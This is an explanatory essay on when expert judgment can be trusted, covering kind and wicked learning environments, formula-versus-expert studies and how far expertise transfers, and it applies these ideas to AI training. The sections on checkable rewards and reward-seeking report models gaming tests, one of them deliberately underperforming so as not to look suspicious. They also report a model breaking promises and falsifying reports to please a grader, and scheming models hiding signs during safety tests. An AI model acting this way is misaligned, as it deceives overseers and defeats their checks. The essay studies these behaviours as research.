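Kahneman and Klein call a setting with stable links between observable cues and later events a high-validity environment. For example, a burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses. Public information probably doesn't reveal that a share is about to rise, because buyers would already have acted on it and pushed up the price. Outcomes in a high-validity environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands but make money over time, so poker can teach skill.

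The amount of practice needed varies widely. A child learns to tell dogs from cats after seeing fairly few of them, while researchers have estimated that a chess master needs 10,000 hours of practice and stores 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Even long experience can leave gaps. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a burning skyscraper whose supports have unexpected damage to their heat shielding. The building might have given signs of danger, but the firefighters had never had a chance to learn them.

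People can lack skill even when their field offers valid cues and a chance to learn them. Baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn which players would succeed, but they often gave too much weight to a player's appearance. So this check is better at ruling skill out than at establishing it. If a field lacks valid cues or a chance to learn them, a run of successes is probably luck.

It can be hard to tell whether a field has valid cues. Experts' failures don't prove that it lacks them, because experts can miss cues that exist, as those in Tetlock's study did. A fairer test is whether any method, including a formula, predicts the outcome better than a simple baseline.

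### Professions where experience helps

The psychologist James Shanteau had already sorted professions by how well their experts perform. In *Competence in experts* (1992), he argued that earlier researchers had paid too little attention to the task itself. The table lists the professions and the main features that separated them.

| | Experts did well | Experts did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Professions | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
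| What they judge | Things, which mostly stay the same | Behaviour, which changes |
| Predictability | Higher | Lower |
| Repetition | Similar tasks recur | Each task is unique |
| Feedback | Available | Unavailable |
| Method | Experts can analyse the problem objectively and break it into parts | Experts have only subjective analysis and can't break the problem down |
| Shared tools | Experts agree on what they are looking at, and decision aids are common | Experts disagree, and decision aids are rare |

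Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, because they did well at some of their tasks and badly at others.

Shanteau used this pattern to explain why two groups of researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts. Each group had generalised from the kind of profession it chose to study. Cognitive psychologists had mostly studied fields such as physics, where the subject matter stays the same, while researchers on decision making had mostly studied fields such as clinical psychology.

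We can't tell from the lists which feature matters most, because the features tend to occur together. Some may also result from expertise. Decision aids are common in accounting partly because accountants understand their task well enough to build them. A profession can therefore move from one list to the other. Early steelmakers had little objective analysis to rely on, but their successors developed it. Intelligence analysts are on the "badly" list, but the organisers of the forecasting tournament gave people doing similar work clear questions and a score for every answer.

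### Kind and wicked environments

Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. In the early 20th century, a physician in a New York hospital became known for diagnosing typhoid fever before other doctors could see any sign of it. He believed the tongue revealed the disease, so he felt each patient's tongue before making his prediction. His predictions came true because he was spreading typhoid from patient to patient with his unwashed hands.

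The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this case to introduce the idea of a wicked learning environment, in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it links each outcome to the judgment that preceded it. The physician's perfect record was no evidence of diagnostic skill, because his own actions had produced the outcomes. Anyone who looked only at that record would have overrated him.

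Hogarth originally defined kind and wicked learning environments in terms of feedback. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) extended the definition by comparing the setting where people learn with the target setting, where they use what they have learned. An environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches and wicked if there is a systematic mismatch. In the paper's example, a manager learns from past employees how well a test predicts job performance, then uses the test to choose among new applicants.

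| Case | Learning setting and target setting | What happens to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| A (kind) | They match | The test predicts performance perfectly |
| B (kind) | They match apart from random error | The test predicts performance imperfectly |
| C (wicked) | The learning setting lacks some of the target cases | The company never hired low scorers, so the manager has not seen how they perform |
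| D (wicked) | The target setting contains only some of the cases in the learning setting | The strongest candidates have stopped applying, and the manager doesn't know |
| E (wicked) | They overlap only in part, for systematic reasons | New employees get excellent mentors, which makes the test look better than it is |
| F (wicked) | They have nothing in common | The manager goes by physical appearance, which has no bearing on performance |

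The typhoid physician belongs in case E, which covers self-fulfilling predictions.

Predictions in a kind environment can be worse than in a wicked one if the kind environment contains enough random error. Random errors tend to cancel out as a person sees more cases, but a systematic mismatch stays the same. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition*, adds that some feedback only makes people more confident in a mistaken belief.

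People usually assume that the two settings match. Even someone who knows that cases are missing may have no good way to correct for them, so Hogarth and colleagues recommend changing the environment where possible. In earlier experiments, Hogarth and Soyer let people watch simulated outcomes, one after another, for probability problems that most people get wrong. The participants' answers were quite accurate.

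### When a formula beats an expert

Researchers have tested Meehl's findings many times since 1954. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour in which an expert and a formula, or another fixed procedure, predicted the same outcomes. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, 63 studies favoured mechanical prediction, 65 showed no real difference and 8 favoured the experts.

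The experts seldom beat the formulas, but they did about as well in nearly half the studies, so the common claim that these results prove formulas beat experts is overstated. The pattern was the same however much experience the experts had. They did relatively worse when they had information from interviewing the patient, which suggests that the extra information sometimes distracted them.

Kahneman and Klein don't conclude from this that clinicians are inept. None of the studies found clinicians missing a strong cue that the formula used. People generally find strong, simple cues if they get enough practice and quick feedback. Formulas do better when the cues are weak, partly because statistics can detect links too faint for a person to notice. Suppose patients with a certain symptom have a 25% chance of relapse, and other patients have a 20% chance. A clinician who has seen 20 of each would,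 on average, see five relapses in one group and four in the other, and could not learn much from that. With 1,000 of each, the expected numbers are 250 and 200, and a statistician would probably detect the difference.

Formulas are also consistent. In a 1970 experiment, Lewis Goldberg gave 29 clinicians the results of a personality test and asked them to judge whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. He then built a formula for each clinician that imitated the weight the clinician gave each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician. It had no information the clinician lacked, but it always gave the same answer for the same scores.

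A simple example shows how much inconsistency can reduce accuracy. Suppose a formula that applies a clinician's usual way of weighing the evidence, without any lapses, has a correlation of 0.40 with the outcome. (A correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 means a perfect one.) If the clinician's actual judgments have a correlation of 0.75 with the formula's, and the lapses are random, then the clinician's correlation with the outcome is only 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30.

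Formulas also do better than people at the other extreme, where cues are so reliable that people make mistakes mainly through occasional lapses of attention. Kahneman and Klein give automatic trains at airports as an example.

Not all of this evidence about formulas counts in favour of AI systems. The formulas in these studies had a recorded outcome to predict and many similar past cases to draw on, which Kahneman and Klein list among the conditions for using one. Nobody derived the 2% estimate about the next model's hidden goals that way. Language models also aren't automatically as consistent as a formula, since they can give a different number when asked the same question again.

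### A weather forecaster and a parole judge

The conditions can be turned into questions about any job. The table applies these questions to a weather forecaster who predicts whether it will rain tomorrow, and a parole judge who predicts whether a prisoner would commit another crime after release.

| Question | Weather forecaster | Parole judge |
|---|---|---|
| Do visible signs reliably go with the outcome? | Yes, over a day or two | Only weakly |
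| Does the person learn the outcome soon and clearly? | Yes, by the next day | Often years later, and only if the police solve the crime |
| Has the person seen enough similar cases with known outcomes? | Yes, hundreds a year | Many hearings, but far fewer known outcomes |
| Does the judgment leave the outcome alone, and visible? | Yes | No, because it decides who gets out |

The two jobs differ most on the last question. *Is teaching a wicked game*, a blog post about education, quotes Hogarth's observation that a meteorologist's forecast doesn't affect the weather, whereas a physician acts on a diagnosis and so changes what happens to the patient. A parole judge's decision can also prevent an outcome from being observed, because if parole is denied, no one can see whether the prisoner would have reoffended on release.

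Suppose a judge considers 100 prisoners, releases the 40 who seem safest, and later learns that 10 of them (25%) reoffended. If 45 of the other 60 (75%) would have reoffended, the judge is very good at telling the two groups apart. If only 15 (25%) would have, the judge did no better than choosing at random. The judge gets the same feedback either way, as in case C of the hiring table, and another thousand hearings would not show which is true.

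A formula built from the same records would not fix the problem either, because those records lack outcomes for the prisoners who stayed in prison. It would still be more consistent than the judge. Psychologists who tested parole officers' predictions in the 1970s found them inaccurate, as one would expect from the table.

Within each job, results also depend on the task. Forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A judge who predicts reoffending badly may still be excellent at interpreting a statute, so *Expertise of Court Judges* (2010) argues for assessing judges task by task.

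### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code does well on most of these questions. A proof contains all the information needed to judge whether it is valid. The reward arrives immediately. The model can attempt far more problems than any person could in a lifetime, and an attempt doesn't change whether the next proof is valid. This looks much more like forecasting rain than granting parole, which is good reason to think that a strong record in proofs reflects real skill.

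Code is a less perfect example because the reward depends on tests that somebody wrote, and a program can pass them all and still fail on an input they left out. Likewise, a check that compares only final answers can reward a model that reasoned badly but got the right answer. The environment is kind to the extent that the check passes good work and rejects bad work.

A model can pass tests without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. One crude method is to mark difficult tests so that the computer skips them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples from recent models. When the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that would reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating in it than in any other public model it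 had tested with the same setup. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

With a long record of passed tests, as with the typhoid physician's record, we therefore need to ask how the successes came about. The checking program mostly settles this for a proof, but someone may have to read what the model did when the task is code.

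### Rewards that depend on a grader's opinion

Where no automatic check exists, the reward comes from people's preferences or another AI model's grades. This feedback is still fast and plentiful, but it reflects only the grader's opinion of the answer, so it can reward mistakes the grader doesn't notice.

A made-up example shows how this can make approval less informative. Before training, a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right, 30 are obviously wrong and 10 are wrong but convincing. The graders approve the right answers and the convincing wrong ones, so 70 pass, and 10 of those 70, about 14%, are wrong. Training then turns half of the obvious errors into right answers and the other half into convincing wrong ones. The model now gives 75 right answers and 25 convincing wrong ones, and the graders approve all 100. Accuracy has risen from 60% to 75%, but the share of approved answers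 that are wrong has also risen, from 14% to 25%.

Real training might turn more of the obvious errors into right answers, or fewer. A grader who sees only the approval rate can't tell.

### Learning what the grader wants

Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model pursue the grader's approval itself, which they call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because a model that aims at the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that aims at what the developers want, as long as the grader rewards what they intended. To tell the two apart, they changed what the model "believed" about its grader and measured whether its behaviour changed.

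They first wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which OpenAI's automatic code grader prefers one thing and some other party prefers the opposite. They gave one copy of the model further training on these documents. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. Then both copies did the same tasks. If R is the share of responses that show a certain behaviour, the measure is

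gap = R(grader wants it, other party doesn't) − R(other party wants it, grader doesn't).

A positive gap means the model sided with the grader. The researchers needed the opposing party because a model that learns only that graders like a style might adopt it, assuming users like it too. They used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because capable models sometimes recognise such a statement as a test.

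The researchers applied this to four stages in the training of OpenAI's o3 model, using versions without safety training. They began with coding style choices that have no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, over OpenAI's leadership and over a fictional European law as training went on. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, its preference between them changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and weaker on the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

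They then tested a behavior that matters more than the use of quotation marks. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish the job without that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded task completion and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the two were reversed.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
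|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% was close to how often the late version broke its promise before it had seen any documents. A second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues also trained three models to please a known party and tried to identify that party from the gaps. This mostly worked, but one model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, since the model they started from already favoured graders. Even if the method does lean towards graders, a constant lean would not explain why the gap grew during o3's training. The researchers also found that the rise was not adequately explained by later versions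 absorbing the documents better, or by several other explanations they examined.

The tested versions of o3 never had safety training, and the results come mostly from coding tasks, so the percentages don't describe the models people use now. The important result is the direction of change. The grader in the documents was automatic, of the kind that gives verifiable rewards, so the problem isn't limited to training on human opinion. Even a fairly kind environment can teach a model both to do the task and to pay attention to whatever decides the score.

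In the OpenAI blog version of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues point out that when the grader is imperfect, a reward-seeking model may pursue what looks correct over what is correct. More training may not help, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets the same high scores as one that aims for correct answers. In Hogarth's terms, the grader is present in the learning setting but may be absent or wrong in the target setting.

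A judge can fail in a new field for lack of skill, or can have the skill and use it to give the answer that someone wants. Researchers studying fire commanders and nurses didn't need to consider the second possibility, though human advisers do this too. Kahneman and Klein's conditions cover only whether a person could have learned to judge well, so a company that consults an AI system also has to ask what the system learned to aim for in training.

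### Where the conditions fit AI systems poorly

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition that people learn from their own experience. AI models also learn from text, much of which records what other people found out. Humans learn from other people's findings too, as the new nurses did when the training programme taught them signs of infection that other nurses had needed years to pick up. A model that was never rewarded for diagnosing infections might still have read the list of those signs. So a lack of direct feedback in a field doesn't show that a model has no skill there.

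Text can pass on tested knowledge only if someone had the feedback, though. The nurses saw which babies became ill, so text can pass on what they learned. If none of the writers had tested knowledge about which AI systems are scheming, a model can't get it from their text. Pre-training doesn't fill that gap, because it gives the model immediate, accurate feedback on which words came next in a document but none on whether the document was true. This makes it a kind environment for learning to predict what people write, including their mistakes.

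Models can also reason at length, but the conditions apply to judgments that come to mind without deliberate thought. Hogarth distinguishes these tacit judgments from deliberate ones, which apply explicit rules and bring in information from outside the immediate situation. Deliberate reasoning can succeed in a situation nobody has met before, as when a mathematician proves a new theorem or an engineer calculates the load on a bridge that hasn't been built.

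According to Hogarth, deliberate reasoning fails when people don't know the right rule for the task or misapply it, and the resulting errors can be enormous. In his example, a shopper expects to pay about $100 for groceries and gets a bill for $2,376.53 because the clerk has misplaced a decimal point. The shopper notices the error in the calculation by relying on a rough intuition about the total. A model with an excellent record in mathematics will probably make few mistakes in applying a rule. But there is no established rule for calculating the probability that another model is scheming, and no reliable sense of what a normal answer would be, so a badly wrong result could go unnoticed.

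A model can also practise on more cases than any human professional will see, and it may detect cues too weak for people to notice, as statistical formulas do. It may therefore be able to learn something in some fields where human intuition is hopeless. But it still needs outcomes to learn from, and more cases don't correct a systematic mismatch.

### Whether anything could teach a system to estimate scheming

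The company's AI system estimated a 2% chance that the next model is scheming. Nobody knows whether there are valid cues for judging this. A model's visible reasoning or its behaviour in tests might reveal scheming, but a scheming model would have a reason to hide such signs. Reward-seeking weakens the evidence further, because a model that seeks a grader's approval may behave well in a safety test simply because it is a test.

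The system gets worse feedback on its risk estimates than a parole judge, who at least hears about some of the prisoners who reoffend. If the estimate is high and the company holds the model back, nobody finds out what the model would have done. If the estimate is low and the company releases it, a scheming model may look harmless until it acts. The system also has few cases to learn from, because a company releases only a few major models a year.

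Hogarth and colleagues' advice to build kinder environments suggests a partial remedy. Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a particular party so that they could check their measurements against a known answer. A developer could similarly train a few hundred models, give some of them a hidden goal, and ask the AI system for the probability that each model has one. The developer could score every answer within minutes. The system would then have a track record of detecting hidden goals, which it now lacks, and the same exercise could serve as training.

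The remaining difficulty is that these practice models may not resemble the next model. A goal that a developer plants through a few days of extra training may leave different traces from one that forms by itself during months of reinforcement learning. If the traces are the same, the exercise is close to case B, and more practice models will improve the system's estimates. If they differ, the system could become very good at finding planted goals but learn little about goals that form by themselves. To narrow the gap, developers could vary how they plant the goals and then score the system on models made by a method it has never seen.

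## Finding how far a human expert's skill reaches

Even in a field with good feedback, professionals may learn a skill that works only on cases much like the ones they practiced on. The same worry applies to an AI system that has learned to find planted goals. To find out how far a person's skill reaches, psychologists alter a task the person does well and measure how much worse they do on the altered version.

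We have good reason to expect experts' skill to drop sharply outside their field. If intuition is recognition, as Simon held, experts can use it only when a new case shares features with cases they remember. Schunn and Anderson write in *Acquiring Expertise in Science* that the most prevalent view of expertise in cognitive psychology is that experts are mostly skilled at recognising the patterns of one field. Other psychologists think experts also share general ways of solving problems, such as working forward from the known facts instead of backward from the goal.

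Skill based on general rules should carry over to other fields much better than skill based on remembered patterns. Anyone who knows the rule for multiplying probabilities can use it on problems of the right form in any subject, while a remembered arrangement of pawns is no use outside chess.

### Chess masters and random boards

The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters consider better moves than weaker players do, though they consider about as many and look no further ahead. They also remember positions far better. After seeing a board for five seconds, the masters he tested could put back 23 or 24 of about 25 pieces.

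In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with a master, a Class A player (a strong amateur) and a beginner. On positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly on the first attempt, the Class A player about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

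Chase and Simon proposed that masters have the same small short-term memory as everyone else but fill it with bigger units. If a person can hold about five "chunks" at once, and a master's chunk is a familiar group of four or five pieces, the master can remember 20 pieces or more. The players put pieces down in quick bursts with pauses in between, which fits the idea that they were recalling one chunk at a time. The master recognised four of nine further positions from published games but recalled those four hardly better than the other five (83% of the pieces against 79%), so he was not just remembering whole games.

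This 1973 experiment had only three participants, and Simon later helped correct it. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments that used random boards. The strongest players remembered more pieces than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was the 1973 experiment, in which the master did slightly worse than the beginner. If skill made no difference, a result this lopsided would come up about once in 600 tries. Most of the experiments were too small to detect the effect on their own.

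The effect is real but small. An extra 400 points on the Elo scale, which ranks chess players, is associated with recalling about one more piece on a random board and about five more on a real one. Gobet and Simon think that masters know so many patterns that a few appear on random boards by chance, and a computer simulation of a growing store of patterns gave similar results. The correction supports the idea that chess skill rests on stored patterns. But it changes how we should picture the limits of a skill, because the masters' advantage shrank as the boards became less familiar and did not disappear.

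The advantage does seem to vanish outside chess. Gobet and Simon mention psychological tests that researchers gave to top masters in the 1920s. The masters did better than other people only on the tests that involved chess material.

### The student who remembered 80 digits

Chess masters may have had unusual minds before they learned the game, so studying them can't show what practice does. Chase and Ericsson avoided this problem by following one person from the start of his training. SF, the student who learned to hear digits as running times, was an undergraduate with an average memory. They paid him to practise recalling digits for about an hour at a time over two years. A researcher read out one digit per second, and made the next list a digit longer after each success and a digit shorter after each failure.

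On the fourth day, SF explained that he had reached his limit. On the fifth, he thought of the digits as running times, and his score jumped. Chase and Ericsson (1980) report in *Skilled Memory* that after more than 250 hours he could recall about 80 digits. He needed other codes for digits that could not be a running time, so he remembered 896 as the age of a very old man, 89.6.

With these codes alone, someone who can hold seven items in memory, each standing for four digits, should get stuck at 28 digits. SF got past this by sorting the codes into groups, and later sorting those groups into larger ones, so that he always knew where to look for the next code. Another student invented good codes from dates and times of day but never planned how to group them, and she got stuck at about 18 digits.

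SF's memory for letters stayed ordinary. *Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (Chase and Ericsson, 1979) reports that he recalled about six consonants in a single session after three months of practice. His digit span was still far below 80 at that point, so the gap between his memory for digits and letters was smaller than a comparison of 80 with six suggests.

SF's way of grouping his codes was not specific to numbers, so it might have helped him remember letters if he had also had codes for them. He had none, and his memory for letters was no better than an ordinary student's. When Chase and Ericsson taught his system to another long-distance runner, that runner was ahead of where SF had been after the same amount of practice, about 75 hours. The method transferred more easily to another runner than to letters because the second runner already knew what the codes referred to.

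### Chemists in charge of Soviet farming

Memory tests leave open whether experts' reasoning is as narrow as their recall. In 1983 the psychologist James Voss and two colleagues asked people to imagine that they headed the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture and had to raise poor crop yields. Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, describe how four groups responded:

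| Group | Time spent working out what the problem was | Solutions | Supporting arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political scientists who studied the Soviet Union | A lot | Few and abstract | Long |
| Other political scientists | A lot | Few and abstract | Short |
| Chemistry professors | Little | Many and concrete | Short |
| Undergraduates on a course about Soviet domestic policy | Little | Many and concrete | Short |

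On these measures, the chemists did no better than the students, despite their years of scientific work. The political scientists who studied other regions approached the problem as the Soviet specialists did but could not argue for their answers at the same length. So part of the specialists' skill was shared by political scientists in general, and part depended on knowing the Soviet Union.

Schunn and Anderson note that the chemists might have had the relevant skills but lacked the knowledge to use them. The students were at least taking a course on the country. The table also describes only the form of people's answers, and a long argument can support a bad plan. Tetlock's specialists forecast no better on average than his dilettantes.

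### Physicians from one case to the next

A doctor who diagnoses one kind of case well may do much worse on another. Until the 1970s, researchers on clinical competence mainly studied general problem-solving ability, according to *Clinical competence* (2007). Then Arthur Elstein and colleagues found that the same person's success varied considerably from case to case, which Elstein called case specificity. Researchers concluded that solving a case depends mostly on knowing about that kind of case. In a note on Elstein's *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), a US health agency concludes that no general approach to clinical problems guarantees even competent work across the areas of one field.

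But success on one case could be a poor guide to the next even if physicians do differ in general ability. One case is a small sample, just as one forecast is. Suppose that physicians' scores on any two cases have a correlation of only 0.2. If the same physicians then took two separate tests of ten varied cases each, the correlation between their average scores would be

(10 × 0.2) / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 0.71.

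With these made-up numbers, general ability would seem to matter hardly at all if physicians were compared on single cases, but a good deal if the same physicians were compared on the longer tests.

Researchers still disagreed about the balance thirty years later. *The impact of case specificity and generalisable skills on clinical performance* (2008) examines history taking, physical examination and communication separately, which is sensible because some may vary more from case to case than others. A physician who listens well probably does so with most patients, but she can't recognise a disease she knows nothing about. To judge a physician fairly, an examiner needs many cases of different kinds, because ten cases of pneumonia would show little about how she handles a rare heart condition.

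### Basketball experts and jars of marbles

Green, Rao and Rothschild (2016), in *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*, scored the same people on a familiar problem and then on the identical problem in an unfamiliar form, which none of these studies did. They had found that earlier attempts gave contradictory results. For example, chess grandmasters should be good at thinking ahead, so economists have tested them on the centipede game. Two players take turns either to stop and take the larger share of a pot or to pass and let it grow. A player who reasons backwards from the last turn stops at once. In one study all 26 grandmasters did that when they played each other, and in another none of the 16 did. Green and colleagues point out that players can gain by cooperating in this game but not in chess, so it was a poor test of chess skill.

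Green and colleagues wanted a task on which they could first show that the experts had a skill. They used forecasts of basketball playoff series that the sports network ESPN collected from a panel of basketball writers, analysts, commentators and executives. The first team to win four games out of seven wins the series. Each expert gave the probability that a given team would win each game, and then the probability that it would win the series.

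An expert's odds for each game imply odds for the series. Suppose an expert gives a team a 65% chance in each of its four home games and 45% in each of its three away games. If one game doesn't affect the next, the team has a 64.1% chance of winning at least four. An expert who says 60% for the series is 4.1 points below what their own game odds imply.

The median gap was 5 points for the experts (average 6.8) and 10 points for readers of an ESPN blog who answered the same questions (average 12.9). The experts also came closer than they would have by using simple rules, such as repeating their odds for the first game. They were skilled at making probabilities fit together, which is different from being right. On the two series that both groups forecast, the experts' game odds were only slightly more accurate than the readers', and the difference could be due to chance. Both groups would have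 scored better by giving each team a 50% chance in every game, because the underdog won both series.

Six months after the 2015 playoffs, the same ESPN editor sent the experts a puzzle. It described seven jars, each with 100 black and red marbles. The experts had to give the probability that at least four marbles would be black if someone drew one from each jar. The researchers had matched the share of black marbles in each jar to the odds that the same expert had given earlier for a game. An expert who could combine the odds for a series could solve this puzzle in the same way.

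Of the 119 experts invited, 44 answered at least one matched problem. The table compares their answers with their earlier answers about basketball, which involved the same numbers.

| | Basketball series | Jars of marbles |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap from the correct or consistent answer | 6.6 points | 13.5 points |
| Answers within 5 points | 54% | 28% |
| Answers within 10 points | 81% | 44% |
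| Picked the most likely way for the series or draw to end | 59% | 47% |

The average gap doubled. The experts would have done better on the jars if they had kept repeating the share of black marbles in the first one. People who had been especially consistent about basketball were hardly any better than the others at the jars, and the correlation between people's average gaps on the two tasks was only 0.08.

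The last problem was the same for everyone. Each of the seven jars held 95 black marbles and 5 red ones. Fewer than four black marbles means at least four red ones, and that is very unlikely:

- Exactly four red: 35 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95³ ≈ 0.000188, where 35 is the number of ways to choose the four jars.
- Exactly five red: 21 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95² ≈ 0.000006.
- Six or seven red: about 0.0000001.

These add up to about 0.0194%, so the chance of at least four black marbles is just over 99.98%. But 60% of the experts answered 95%, which is the chance of drawing a black marble from a single jar. They put the chance of failure at 1 in 20 when it was about 1 in 5,000. Only 27% answered 99% or 100%.

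Boredom probably doesn't explain the drop. The typical expert spent about nine minutes on the five problems, and faster experts did about as well as slower ones. The experts also improved, although nobody told them whether their answers were right. Between the first two matched problems and the last two, their average error fell from 15 points to 11, and the rate at which they picked the most likely ending rose from 35% to 56%, about the same as for basketball.

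That improvement may have come from their expertise. Green and colleagues gave the same problems to people recruited online, and adjusted the pay until these people's first answers were about as good as the experts'. The online group never got better at picking the most likely ending. On the main probability question, the two groups improved at rates too similar to tell apart. If the result about endings holds up, a test with one unfamiliar problem would underrate experts who can adapt after a few tries. But the comparison is weak evidence because the groups may have differed in other ways.

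A more serious problem with the study is that the experts chose the basketball odds themselves but were given the numbers for the jars. Someone who already thought a team had a 65% chance of winning the series could have chosen game odds to match, and would have looked consistent without combining any probabilities. Green and colleagues accept that producing the numbers may have helped. If it did, the experts had a different skill from the one the researchers had in mind, but that skill still failed them when the problem changed. The study covers only one change to one kind of judgment, so it can't show how often other skills would fail as easily.

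### Boundaries inside a profession

The basketball experts lost much of their advantage without leaving the subject of probability. Something similar can happen to people who never change jobs. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for real skill in some of a profession's tasks and little or none in others, and they think most professions are like this. An auditor may be an expert on "hard" data such as accounts receivable, the money that customers owe, but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. This example comes from a personal message Shanteau sent them, so it is more an informed opinion than a measured result.

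If an auditor is good at judging whether customers will pay but not at detecting fraud, feedback would explain the difference. She soon learns whether customers paid what they owed, but may never hear about a fraud she missed.

Klein is mostly interested in people who are doing their usual job but meet a new situation, such as a physician faced with an unfamiliar disease. Kahneman is more interested in people who use familiar knowledge for an unfamiliar purpose. For example, an intelligence analyst may know a conflict in detail and get plenty of feedback on forecasts for the next few weeks, then have to forecast the situation ten years ahead. The financial analysts who can judge a company but not its stock have the same problem.

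An analyst who starts answering a different kind of question is still talking about the same company or conflict, so the change is harder to notice than a physician's lack of experience with a disease. The name of a profession or subject is therefore a poor guide to how far someone's skill extends. A client who wants an auditor to look for fraud should ask about frauds she has found and missed, even if she has a good record of auditing receivables.

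### Superforecasters in the laboratory

Some skills do reach further. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, gave two online surveys to superforecasters, to ordinary forecasters from the same tournaments and to undergraduates. The second survey included five puzzles that called for Bayes' theorem, one of them about breast cancer screening. In that puzzle, 1% of women who attend screening at age 40 have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. Respondents had to work out how likely it was that a woman with a positive result had cancer.

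Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive. Of the other 990, about 95 test positive. The chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer is therefore 8 out of 103, or about 7.8%. Forty percent of the superforecasters came within a percentage point of this answer, compared with 18% of the ordinary forecasters and 11% of the undergraduates. The superforecasters also did best on the other four puzzles.

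But when superforecasters got a puzzle wrong, they were usually about as far from the right answer as other people who got it wrong. If they had better intuition about probability, even their mistakes should have been smaller. More superforecasters seem to have known Bayes' theorem, or thought to use it.

The surveys also tested how precisely people interpreted phrases such as "almost certain", and whether they chose the more informative of two medical tests. The superforecasters came first or tied for first on every kind of task. An overall score correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in one survey and 0.60 in the other. The separate skills correlated only weakly with each other, at about 0.20 on average.

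This does not prove that practice at forecasting made anyone better at puzzles. Superforecasters score higher than average on intelligence tests, and the ordinary forecasters in the study had worked alone and had no training in probability. People may also have become superforecasters because they already reasoned well about probability. But someone who only wants to know whom to trust can often ignore the cause. If people with good forecasting records also tend to solve these puzzles, the record is useful information about them. This is still a link between fairly similar tasks, since both depend on handling probabilities with care.

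### Graduate training and experimental design

Researchers need to follow people through training to show that the training itself carries over. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett, 1988) compared students near the start of graduate school with students two years further on, and retested some of the same students later. Training in psychology and medicine greatly improved statistical reasoning and the ability to spot flawed comparisons, including in problems about everyday life. Students of law, psychology and medicine all improved at reasoning about "if" statements. Chemistry students did not improve at any of these, probably because chemists can usually control their experiments tightly and so get less practice with messy evidence. Chemists are no less scientific than psychologists, so the benefit seems to have come from particular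 methods that students learned and used often.

Studies of experimental design help show the limits of such methods. In 1993 Jan Maarten Schraagen asked people to design a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. Professors who studied the senses and professors from other parts of psychology approached the task similarly, and more systematically than graduate students or undergraduates. But other specialists in the senses judged the sensory researchers' designs to be much better. The other professors' designs were logical but would probably have failed for practical reasons.

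Schunn and Anderson thought a single attempt might be unfair to the outsiders, because real scientists learn from their results. They gave participants two theories of what causes the spacing effect, the tendency to remember things better when study sessions are further apart, and asked them to design experiments to decide between the theories. A computer simulated the results, so participants could see what happened and try again. They tested four psychologists who studied memory, six who worked in other areas of psychology, and 30 undergraduates from a range of subjects.

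Any skills that the six outsiders shared with the memory researchers but not with the students probably came from scientific training rather than from specialising in memory. Schunn and Anderson found many such skills in both designing and interpreting experiments. Many of the undergraduates lacked them, despite being bright and motivated.

The sample was small, with only ten professors, all in psychology, and the researchers had deliberately picked a problem that needed no technical vocabulary. A psychologist asked to plan an experiment in particle physics would have much less relevant knowledge.

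### Which parts of a skill travel

The skills that carried over in these studies were mostly methods that people could have written down, such as Bayes' theorem or the rule of changing one thing at a time in an experiment, while those that didn't mostly depended on recognising something familiar. Even among the basketball experts, a few had a method. One seems to have simulated the draws and got every probability right to the nearest percentage point. Another sent the editor a spreadsheet with equally good probabilities. They did well because they calculated, and the calculation is the same for marbles as for games.

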